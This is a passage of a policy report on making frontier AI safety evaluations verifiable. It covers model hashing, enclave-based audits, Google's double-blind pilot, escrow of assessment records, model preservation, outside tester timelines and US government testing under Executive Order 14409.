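In the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind reported a full safety evaluation that focused on Deep Think mode. The model reached none of the critical levels. Its average human-adjusted score on a set of AI research tasks was 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Deep Think did not make the model more dangerous in cyberattacks, and when Google accounted for the cost of the extra computing, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it.

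The earlier conclusion that the model was below the critical levels therefore still held, but Google needed new tests to establish that. It dated the results only to February, so outsiders can't tell whether it had them before it released the upgrade on 12 February. Google could have avoided the argument by naming the snapshot behind Deep Think on the day of the release.

While people still believed that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued that its critics were focusing on the wrong issue. He said that a model's abilities depend on how much computing it uses for each answer, so anyone willing to pay could already have built something similar around Gemini 3 Pro. Brown wanted developers to measure what a model can do with, for example, $1,000 of computing, and argued that releasing a mode like Deep Think would then add little risk. Mowshowitz replied that working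 out how to use so much computing is a large part of the difficulty, so a ready-made version still gives more people access to the ability. On either view, the same weights can be far more capable with a larger computing budget, so a record of what a developer tested should include the budget used.

### Naming, hashing and signing the model

The easiest remedy is for the developer to state in the system card which fixed snapshot it tested, and to return the same snapshot name through its API. For the five companies that already document fixed snapshots, this might take one extra line per model. A name doesn't prove anything by itself, but it makes the claim specific enough that anyone who found that the company had tested another version could show it was false.

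A hash identifies the model more exactly. The developer hashes the files that contain the weights and puts the result in the sealed report. Any further training changes the weights and therefore the hash, and publishing the hash does not reveal the weights. To cover the rest of the product, the developer could compute

m = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ h₃ ‖ h₄),

where h₁ is the hash of the weights, h₂ of the system prompt, h₃ of the filters, and h₄ of the settings, including the computing budget. The system prompt may be short enough for somebody to guess, so it needs a random value in front of it, like the one in the sealed report. If the developer publishes all four hashes before the test and again at release, outsiders can see which parts have changed.

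Hashes don't show how much a part has changed. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt alters h₂ as completely as rewriting all the instructions, and a company that updates its filters every day would publish a new h₃ every day. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that what a company must do should depend on the change. A large shift in the model's abilities or in how often it refuses harmful requests would require a new evaluation. A measurable drift in the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts would require new documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter would require a dated log entry. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations and warn that a company could tune its model to the fixed prompts.

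The developer can also sign m with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the developer signed that exact combination. This is most useful for open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes, because people often download them from someone other than the developer. They can hash their copy and compare it with the signed value.

Outsiders cannot hash a closed model because they do not have its files. The company could sign the hash of the model it tested but run a different model on its servers, and customers would still see the tested model's hash. Replicate, one of the hosts in the study, labels every version it runs with a hash and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can note the hash and return to the same version later. As Abraham and Bucknall argue, this shows that permanent version labels are practical, but customers still have to trust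 Replicate to run the version on the label.

### Running the test inside secure hardware

Secure hardware can replace much of that trust in the company. Some processors can run programs in an enclave, a protected area whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. Each chip derives a signing key from a secret the manufacturer built into it. When an enclave starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash. Anyone can check this signed statement, called an attestation, against the manufacturer's certificates. If the software in the enclave hashes the model before testing it, the attestation can also cover the model.

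Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to connect a test to the model that the public uses:

1. The developer sends its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends its encrypted test. Neither can see the other's material.
2. The enclave hashes the model and the test, runs the test, and signs a statement that links both hashes to the result. It publishes the statement in a transparency log.
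3. The developer loads the model into another enclave to serve customers. That enclave stops if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the log.
4. A customer sends a question and receives the answer with a signed statement linking the model, the question, the answer and the test result.

The last two steps link the tested model to the released model, which none of the nine companies does. They would also catch honest mistakes, such as putting the wrong version on a server.

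Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. They compressed the model's weights to four bits each because Nitro has limited memory and the prototype could not use a graphics processor (GPU). Speed and cost are per token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step.

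| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU, model not compressed to four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At the paper's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that is the ratio between the costs of an ordinary processor ($2.61) and the GPU ($0.12). Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with GPUs that support enclaves.

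The compression means that the tested model again differs from the released one. An enclave can sign a statement that it made the compressed model from the full one, which lets the developer test the compressed model and release the full one. Schnabl and colleagues consider this test a valid approximation. But the full model answered 7.5 percentage points more of the general-knowledge questions correctly, partly because it could take in longer texts, and a similar gap on a hacking test could hide a dangerous ability.

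Everyone involved must also trust the hardware manufacturer. In the prototype this is Amazon, which runs the cloud service as well. Researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. A developer could repeat the test on hardware from different manufacturers so that sceptics can choose which attestation to believe, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the model.

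### Google's double-blind pilot

Google has tried a related method on one of its own commercial models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot in August, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. Evaluators who send secret questions through Google's API reveal them to Google, which could then train on them, even by accident, but Google doesn't want to give evaluators the model's weights.

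The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, in an enclave on Google's cloud with a single Nvidia H100 GPU. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test on content that would be harmful in Singapore. In an earlier pilot in 2024, the software nonprofit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, but they used the old model GPT-2 and only five rows of test data.

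Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, a figure they took from an Nvidia article and did not measure in the pilot. Legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles.

The pilot fell short of its own design in ways that require outsiders to trust Google. Both sides were supposed to inspect the code, or to let software confirm that the hidden parts could not send data out. Some of Google's code was proprietary and went through neither check, which AVERI accepted. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

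Trask and colleagues set out to keep the questions and the weights secret, and they describe no step that links the model in the enclave to the one behind Google's public service. Nothing suggests that Google loaded a different model, but the pilot could not have detected a switch. Adding the last two steps from *Attestable Audits* would close this gap, but every customer's conversation would then have to run in an enclave, as well as the test. The largest models also need many GPUs working together, and Trask and colleagues say the next thing to build is enclaves that span many machines.

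### When an old assessment can cover a new model

A developer can sometimes change a model without repeating the full assessment. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) allows this for a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer compares the new model with a reference model whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. The new model qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, if it scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and if no known difference in its design or safeguards would raise the risk.

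A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models together, as Anthropic might with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that Opus, the most capable, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, much of the safety work can carry over to them. This is reasonable for dangerous abilities, since a weaker model is unlikely to be better at designing a pathogen. It is less convincing for safeguards, because a smaller model may be easier to trick, so the developer should still test each model's safeguards separately.

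A developer has good reason to want its model to qualify, because it then no longer needs independent outside evaluators for that model, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. The public therefore gets the least evidence about the models for which the developer relies most on its own comparison.

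Google would have struggled to pass the test with the upgraded Deep Think if Gemini 3 Pro were the reference, given the gains on puzzles and AI research tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash would also be unlikely to pass against Gemini 3.1 Pro on the automation of AI research, where its benchmark score was much higher, though it might still pass on biological weapons risk. It makes sense to compare models one risk at a time, as Google did when it ran new tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash only for cyberattack risk.

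Google usually justifies relying on old tests by pointing to its low alert thresholds. This argument is weaker than the Code's because it is a forecast about models that may not exist yet, while the Code requires a comparison between two models that the developer can measure. Google wrote in its 2025 framework that it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that the safety margin is no longer adequate, but it judges for itself when that has happened. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 version, finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

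The developer that tested its 10 February checkpoint could use the Code's approach to check whether those tests apply to the released model. On 25 February, it would run a short set of benchmarks on both the checkpoint and the final model, then add the scores and both models' hashes to the report before sealing it the next day. If the scores matched and the safeguards were the same, the earlier test results could reasonably be applied to the released model. If the final model did much better at hacking, the developer would have to repeat the cyberattack tests before 1 March or postpone the release.

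## Leaving the record with an outside holder

A developer that publishes only the hash of a report can delete the report if the results later look embarrassing, and nobody can reconstruct it from the hash. Escrow prevents this because the developer deposits the report with an independent holder, who keeps it and discloses it under conditions fixed in advance.

### How software escrow works

Businesses already use escrow for source code, the text programmers need to repair or change a program. VITA's *Source code escrow*, part of Virginia's manual for buying state IT, explains that escrow protects a customer if the supplier cannot or does not support the software, for example after going bankrupt. The code stays secret until that happens.

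The lawyer Sonia Baldia, in *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, describes the usual arrangement between a supplier, a customer and an escrow agent:

1. The supplier sends the agent its source code, instructions for building the program, and documentation. It makes a new deposit with each new version.
2. The agent checks that the deposit is complete, stores it securely and records everything it does with it.
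3. A customer who believes it is now entitled to the code, because the supplier has gone bankrupt or broken its contract, sends the agent a written notice.
4. The agent tells the supplier, usually within five business days, and the supplier usually has 30 days to object.
5. If the supplier doesn't object, the agent hands over the code. If it does, the agent keeps the code until the two sides agree or an arbitrator or court decides.

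A safety record needs stricter terms, because the depositor may be the one who wants to hide it. Under the software terms, a developer could block disclosure for months just by objecting. Baldia also notes that agents can usually end the agreement if a bill stays unpaid for 30 days, and that they then return the deposit. A developer could therefore get an unfavourable report back by not paying for its storage. A safety record also has to be deposited before each release, whereas Escrow London's *SAAS ESCROW SINGLE BENEFICIARY AGREEMENT TEMPLATE*, a commercial contract, calls for a new deposit afterwards.

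Terms like those in the right-hand column would suit a safety record better:

| Question | Source code | Safety assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What does the holder receive? | Code, build instructions, documentation | Full report, raw results, decision minutes, hashes of the tested and released models |
| Who may open it? | The customer | A regulator, or an auditor it appoints |
| What triggers opening? | Bankruptcy, breach of contract, abandoned product | A fixed date, a serious incident or a regulator's request |
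| Can the depositor block it? | Yes, until an arbitrator or court decides | No, though it can ask for cuts to any public copy |
| How long does the holder keep it? | Until the agreement ends | At least ten years |
| Who pays? | Whoever the contract names | The developer, in advance |

In the earlier example, the developer meets on 26 February 2027 and decides to release its model on 1 March. It would deposit the report and raw results with the outside holder on the morning before the meeting, and the minutes that evening. Each time, the holder would check that the files open, compute their hashes and return a signed receipt with the time of arrival. The two receipts would show that the holder received the report before the minutes. The holder would also enter the hashes in a public log, so that it couldn't swap a file or back-date a receipt to help the developer.

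Someone may need to read these files years later. Escrow London asks depositors for passwords, encryption keys and a description of the software needed to rebuild the product, and raw test results would need similar information.

A bare timestamp reveals nothing about the report and requires little trust in anyone. With escrow, the developer has to trust the holder to keep the file secret, and the public has to trust the holder to produce it when needed. In return, the developer can't get rid of an unfavourable report after depositing it. It can still choose not to deposit one, so the hypothetical company that ran twelve tests and reported nine could deposit only those nine. If it also had to deposit its computers' automatic log of every test run, a reader could spot the missing three.

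### Choosing a holder

A regulator is the strongest holder, because it can demand missing files and punish a developer that withholds them. But many countries have no AI regulator, and a government that buys a developer's products may be reluctant to find fault with them.

A commercial escrow agent has secure storage and no stake in the results, but it can't judge whether a biological-weapons test was done well. The supplier typically chooses the agent, according to VITA, so the agent has a reason to keep the supplier happy. Agents also resist liability for releasing a deposit, so if the developer objected to a release, the agent would probably wait for a court order.

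An auditor could understand the record as well as store it, but the main worry is that the developer would be paying the auditor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor may be lenient with a developer in the hope of future work, even if its fee doesn't depend on its findings. They want lead auditors to own no shares in the developer and call for urgent research into ways to pay auditors without relying on the companies they audit.

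An industry body could set one deposit format for all developers, but it would hold reports unfavourable to its own members. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. This nonprofit would be a more credible holder than an industry body.

A developer could also use more than one holder. If a commercial agent stored an encrypted copy and a regulator held the key, neither could read the record alone.

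### What developers file today

No AI developer is known to have placed its safety assessments in escrow. One could have done so without the public knowing, because developers usually hire outside assessors under confidential contracts and, as Brundage and colleagues point out, sometimes don't disclose who the assessors are.

The closest existing equivalent to an escrow deposit is the Model Report that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice give to the AI Office. The developer may redact it only where national security law requires, and the AI Office can ask for more samples of the model's test answers. A report submitted before the release serves most of the same purposes as a deposit.

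Leaving the record with an outside holder falls short when the developer uses the allowance for late delivery in the European Commission's Code. The Code also lets a developer provide access through a public link. If that link leads to the developer's own website, the developer can change the file later, so the AI Office would have to save and hash a copy on the first day.

Under the Code's ten-year record-keeping rule, the developer keeps the records itself and hands them over only on request, so the rule does not create a deposit. The developer doesn't have to keep its records of key decisions in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks. A file that staff put together in 2029 about a decision made in 2027 is much weaker evidence than minutes deposited on the day of the decision.

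California's transparency reports are not deposits either, because the developer keeps the unredacted version itself.

### Keeping the old model

Some questions can't be answered from documents. If a regulator suspects in 2029 that a hacking test from 2027 was too easy, it needs the old model so it can run a harder test, but the developer will probably have withdrawn that model by then. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) reports a median of about 16 months between release and retirement for 22 models from three providers.

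Researchers already find that models they have tested are later withdrawn or changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports 13 months of bias tests on language models, during which providers retired two of the models, removed a third and changed a fourth without renaming it. Ten of the fifteen models named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) could no longer be queried by the end of the study. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examines 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of those mentions, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication.

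A newer model is a poor substitute for an older one. Ku and Siddiqui compared two models' decisions to approve or decline in 50 cases. The models disagreed on 19, although the hosting company Groq recommends the second as a replacement for the first. The models ran with different settings, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Even the original model may not repeat itself exactly, so an auditor would have to measure this variation before accusing a developer of misreporting a score. If a model gives the same answer n times in a row, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for how often it would answer differently is about

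3.84 / (n + 3.84).

After 30 identical answers, the true rate of differing answers could still be as high as 11.4%. It takes 157 identical answers to bring that limit below 2.4%. The formula assumes the runs are independent, and Ku and Siddiqui caution that this may not hold for models on shared servers.

Rerunning an assessment would require the developer to preserve the model's weights, system prompt, tools and settings. Ku and Siddiqui propose that the record also state whether the model is still running, in escrow, free to download or gone, and what arrangement supports any claim that it has been preserved. If the model can't be preserved, *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) suggests that researchers publish its raw answers or name an open-weight substitute with a measured baseline. An auditor could use the raw answers to check the original scoring, but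 couldn't ask the model new questions.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were safety, users' attachment to particular models, research and the possible welfare of the models, not evidence for auditors. The pledge falls short of escrow because Anthropic holds the weights itself. It also might not cover a checkpoint that Anthropic tested but never released, which an auditor would need if the tested and released models differed. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests arranging for others to take over the weights if the company closes.

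Storing a model is much cheaper than keeping it in service, and Anthropic calls preserving the weights a "low-cost first step". Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. The company still offers Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026, to paying users, but does not promise to do the same for other models. An auditor would need only the stored copy and enough computing power to run it for a few weeks.

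Handing the weights to an outside holder would create another place they could be stolen from. It would usually be safer for the developer to keep the weights, deposit their hash, and produce a matching model on request. If the developer couldn't produce one, the regulator could treat the original result as unproven. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

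### Reconstructing the order of events

Deposits show which records existed and when, but not what the decision-makers did with them. To find that out, someone has to examine the company's internal records.

Brundage works at AVERI, the nonprofit that took part in Google's double-blind pilot. He and his colleagues propose four levels of audit. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system and take most of the company's statements at face value. At the second, they spend months reading release checklists, decision records and logs of concerns staff raised with management. They also interview staff and repeat a sample of the company's evaluations. They could then conclude that the company had followed its own release procedure for a particular model, which would be strong evidence that the safety assessment came before the release.

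*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes checks for auditors who work inside a company and report to its board. An auditor could search the board's minutes for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns, compare the tested model's hash with the released one's, and check the training code's history for undocumented changes.

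In the March 2027 example, an auditor might find these entries:

| Record | Entry | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing calendar | 3 February: staff book a launch event for 1 March | The company chose the date before the tests |
| Computing log | 10–20 February: hacking tests run on checkpoint A | When the tests ran, and on which model |
| Report's version history | 24 February: an editor changes "moderate" risk to "low" | Someone may have softened a finding |
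| File access log | 26 February, 14:10: two of five committee members open the report | The other three may not have read it |
| Committee minutes | 26 February, 15:00: the committee approves the release | The decision came after the report |
| Release log | 1 March: model B goes live | B's hash differs from A's, so the company released another version |

The dates are in the right order, but the auditor has several reasons to doubt that the assessment shaped the decision. Each could have an innocent explanation. The editor may have lowered the rating because engineers had added a safeguard, and the other three members may have read a printed copy. The auditor would have to ask the editor and those members whether that is what happened.

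Staff can also falsify records. Git, the most common program for tracking changes to code, lets people set the date on their own changes, so an auditor should compare that date with the server's own log of when the change arrived. A forger would have to make the false dates agree across several systems, possibly run by different teams. Even so, Brundage and colleagues say that a second-level audit could catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results but not sophisticated fraud. Only their fourth level aims to rule out deliberate deception, and in January 2026 they considered it infeasible.

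Auditors also need to get the logs before they are deleted. In a sample audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, a company's routine deletion rules erase important data before investigators can use it. Depositing a copy of the relevant logs along with the report would avoid this.

### Leaks, cost and unread deposits

Records left with an outside holder could leak. A full report on biological weapons could contain instructions that help an attacker, and Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. A holder with deposits from every developer would be an attractive target for thieves.

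Developers can reduce this risk without giving up escrow. They could deposit only the hashes of the most dangerous passages and let auditors read the passages themselves in what Gomez and colleagues call a clean room, where computers have no outside network access and block copying. They could also encrypt the deposit and split the key among five holders so that any three can recover it. To do this, the developer picks a random quadratic curve whose value at zero is the key and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any three points determine the curve, and so the key, but two reveal nothing about the key. Holders can't check an encrypted file for blank pages, so an auditor would have to inspect the deposit before the developer encrypts it.

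Cost is a weaker objection. Storing documents is cheap, and most of the expense is paying experts to examine them. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more. California's fuller reporting duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and $600,000 is 0.12% of that threshold. The continuous audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year, which would be a heavier burden for a small developer.

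A more serious problem is that deposits may go unread. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have to follow it, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the AI Act's computing threshold within a few years. The AI Office could not closely read hundreds of full reports with the staff the experts described.

A deposit that no one reads can't stop a bad release, but it can help investigators afterwards. If an outside holder had kept OpenAI's internal documents, for example, California's attorney general could have demanded them from that holder in his dispute with the company over subpoenaed records.

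Random checks would also discourage developers from depositing blank or unfinished files. If a regulator closely read one deposit in five, chosen at random, a developer that made five bad deposits would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being caught at least once.

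## Outside testers and governments as witnesses

An outside tester that examines a model before its release has its own records of when it got access, which version it received and what it found. Unlike a timestamp service or an escrow agent, which has never used the model, the tester can contradict a developer that later misstates any of these facts.

### What a tester can confirm

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, gathers what developers and testers have published about outside access. The entry for OpenAI's GPT-5 is unusually complete. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. So one set of outside findings existed six days before the release.

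Faking dates like these would require two organisations to tell the same lie and have emails, contracts and access logs that match it. But the tester is not fully independent. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". This is probably more a reason to expect gently worded findings than false dates, because a false date is easy to disprove and would ruin a tester's reputation.

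A tester can vouch only for its own work. Suppose a developer gives an outside laboratory access to a model on 1 February 2027, and the laboratory reports on hacking risks three weeks later. The developer releases the model on 1 March but does not run its own biological-weapons tests until 10 March. The laboratory can truthfully confirm that it tested the model before release, even though the assessment was unfinished on release day. Confirming that the whole assessment was finished is a job for an auditor, who would need the developer's list of planned tests and its internal records.

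Access doesn't always produce findings. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received one checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take "a significant amount of time" to develop and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this, but a less candid company could have listed Apollo among its testers without mentioning that it gave no formal assessment.

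Outside testers can confirm when they tested a model more easily than which version they tested. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers usually reach a model through an API, so unless the test runs in secure hardware, they depend on the developer to name the version correctly. After release, they can repeat some tests on the public model, and if the scores are very different, the developer has probably changed something.

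### How long testers have had

The table below gives the main figures from miclchen's compilation, which runs to April 2026. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked the results, so individual figures could be wrong. The compilation includes only models for which someone disclosed a duration, and those may not be typical.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time with the model before release |
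|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Several groups | About 2.5 months, inferred from the testing period |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days in the system card, three weeks in METR's report |
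| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, starting four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | A week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

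In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had had six months. One of the GPT-4 testers told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. The newspaper also reported that some testers would get less than a week with o3. The published figures for METR are longer, but both can be true because testers of the same model often get different amounts of time.

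After that report, METR had longer with GPT-5 than with any earlier OpenAI model for which the compilation gives it a figure. The shortest period in the table came later, with Claude Opus 4.6. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share one connection with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. Seven days of access may therefore allow much less than seven days of testing.

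Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for testing most kinds of severe risk by most methods. Of the recent models in the table, only GPT-5 was available to an outside tester for that long. METR got access exactly 20 business days before the release, although it spent about three weeks of that time on the evaluation.

The UK AI Security Institute's own estimates also suggest that its three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 were enough for light tests at most. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute wrote before it took its present name in February 2025, describes three levels of testing. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Standard tests, which include some manual attacks by experts, take one to two weeks. The most thorough tests can take several weeks. Anthropic can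 truthfully say that a government institute tested the model before release, but how much weight that deserves depends on how long the institute had.

Some evaluators want testing to begin during training. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that a badly behaved model could already do harm during training or internal tests. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes a similar case, while accepting that tests before release are probably still necessary. Earlier testing would leave more time to act on a bad result. But earlier checkpoints have less in common with the released model, so although a tester's statement would be better evidence of timing, it would reveal less about the model the public is using. The UK institute has considered doing most of its testing on such "proxy" models, but conceded that nobody yet knows how to define when a proxy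 is similar enough.

### Who may publish, and when

Testers sign confidentiality agreements because they handle trade secrets and sometimes learn how to make a model help with weapons. As a result, the developer usually publishes first, in its system card, and the tester publishes later or not at all.

METR publishes its own dated reports on some models. OpenAI summarizes outside tests in its system cards and supports testers in publishing more detail after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". Such a review is reasonable for a passage about pathogens, but it also gives the company being checked a say in what the checker publishes, and readers can't see what the company asked the tester to remove.

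The UK AI Security Institute sends its results to the developer before release. It gives each company and each testing exercise a code name so that people outside the team can't tell whose model it is examining. It doesn't certify models as safe, because it considers the science too immature. Google said in August 2025 that the institute had tested Gemini 2.5. One sentence from the institute giving the dates would have been stronger evidence than Google's assurance.

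The institute also writes, reviews and approves its experiments and a draft report before it receives a model, leaving only details such as the final prompts until later. A timestamped copy of that plan in a public record would serve the same purpose as a developer's sealed plan.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, does similar work. In May 2026, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and testing can take place in classified facilities.

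A month later CAISI stopped publishing reports. Officials had told it to pause them while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the commerce secretary why CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and why it had no permanent head. One director had served four days and the next about three months.

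CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

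Because CAISI has stopped publishing, its tests become public only if a developer mentions them. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that CAISI had a one-week window. This helps to date the assessment, but it is again the developer's account, and there is no CAISI publication to confirm it.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. It creates a second, separate channel for government testing, which works as follows:

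1. Security agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom it selects together with the government.

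The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the partners use the model to defend their networks, that is a release, so the government's review comes at the right point. But the order says "up to" 30 days and sets no minimum, so a developer could comply by giving the government two days. The tests also cover only cyber abilities, so a completed review would not confirm that anyone had assessed biological weapons or loss of control.

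Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of it, based on sources. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they plan to release.

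Those last two provisions would produce very good evidence. The logs would show to the minute when the government had access, and using a near-final version would leave little doubt about which model the government had tested. But testing this late leaves less time to fix any problems the government finds. And since the logs are secret, the public can learn what they contain only if an official or a developer describes them.

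Outsiders can't be sure which companies take part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the framework with officials on 4 August, but attending a meeting doesn't commit a company to submit its models. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that firms left out of the briefing won't volunteer for a process they know so little about. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

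In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, which makes them more credible than testers who need a company's goodwill.

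A separate safety pact may soon produce more witnesses. In September 2026 Trump asked leading developers to sign it voluntarily. According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the six signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) agreed on 3 December to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pact is not binding, and how much it adds to the public evidence will depend on whether the auditors may publish what they examined and when they examined it.

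### Is the review a licence?

On paper, the order does not require government approval before a model's release. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order sets no penalty for a developer that refuses access, and it gives no official the power to stop a release.

The wording reflects an argument inside the administration. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that officials had considered requiring government approval, and that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, raised objections with the president in person. When the period fell to 30 days, Sacks called it a "game changer", because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

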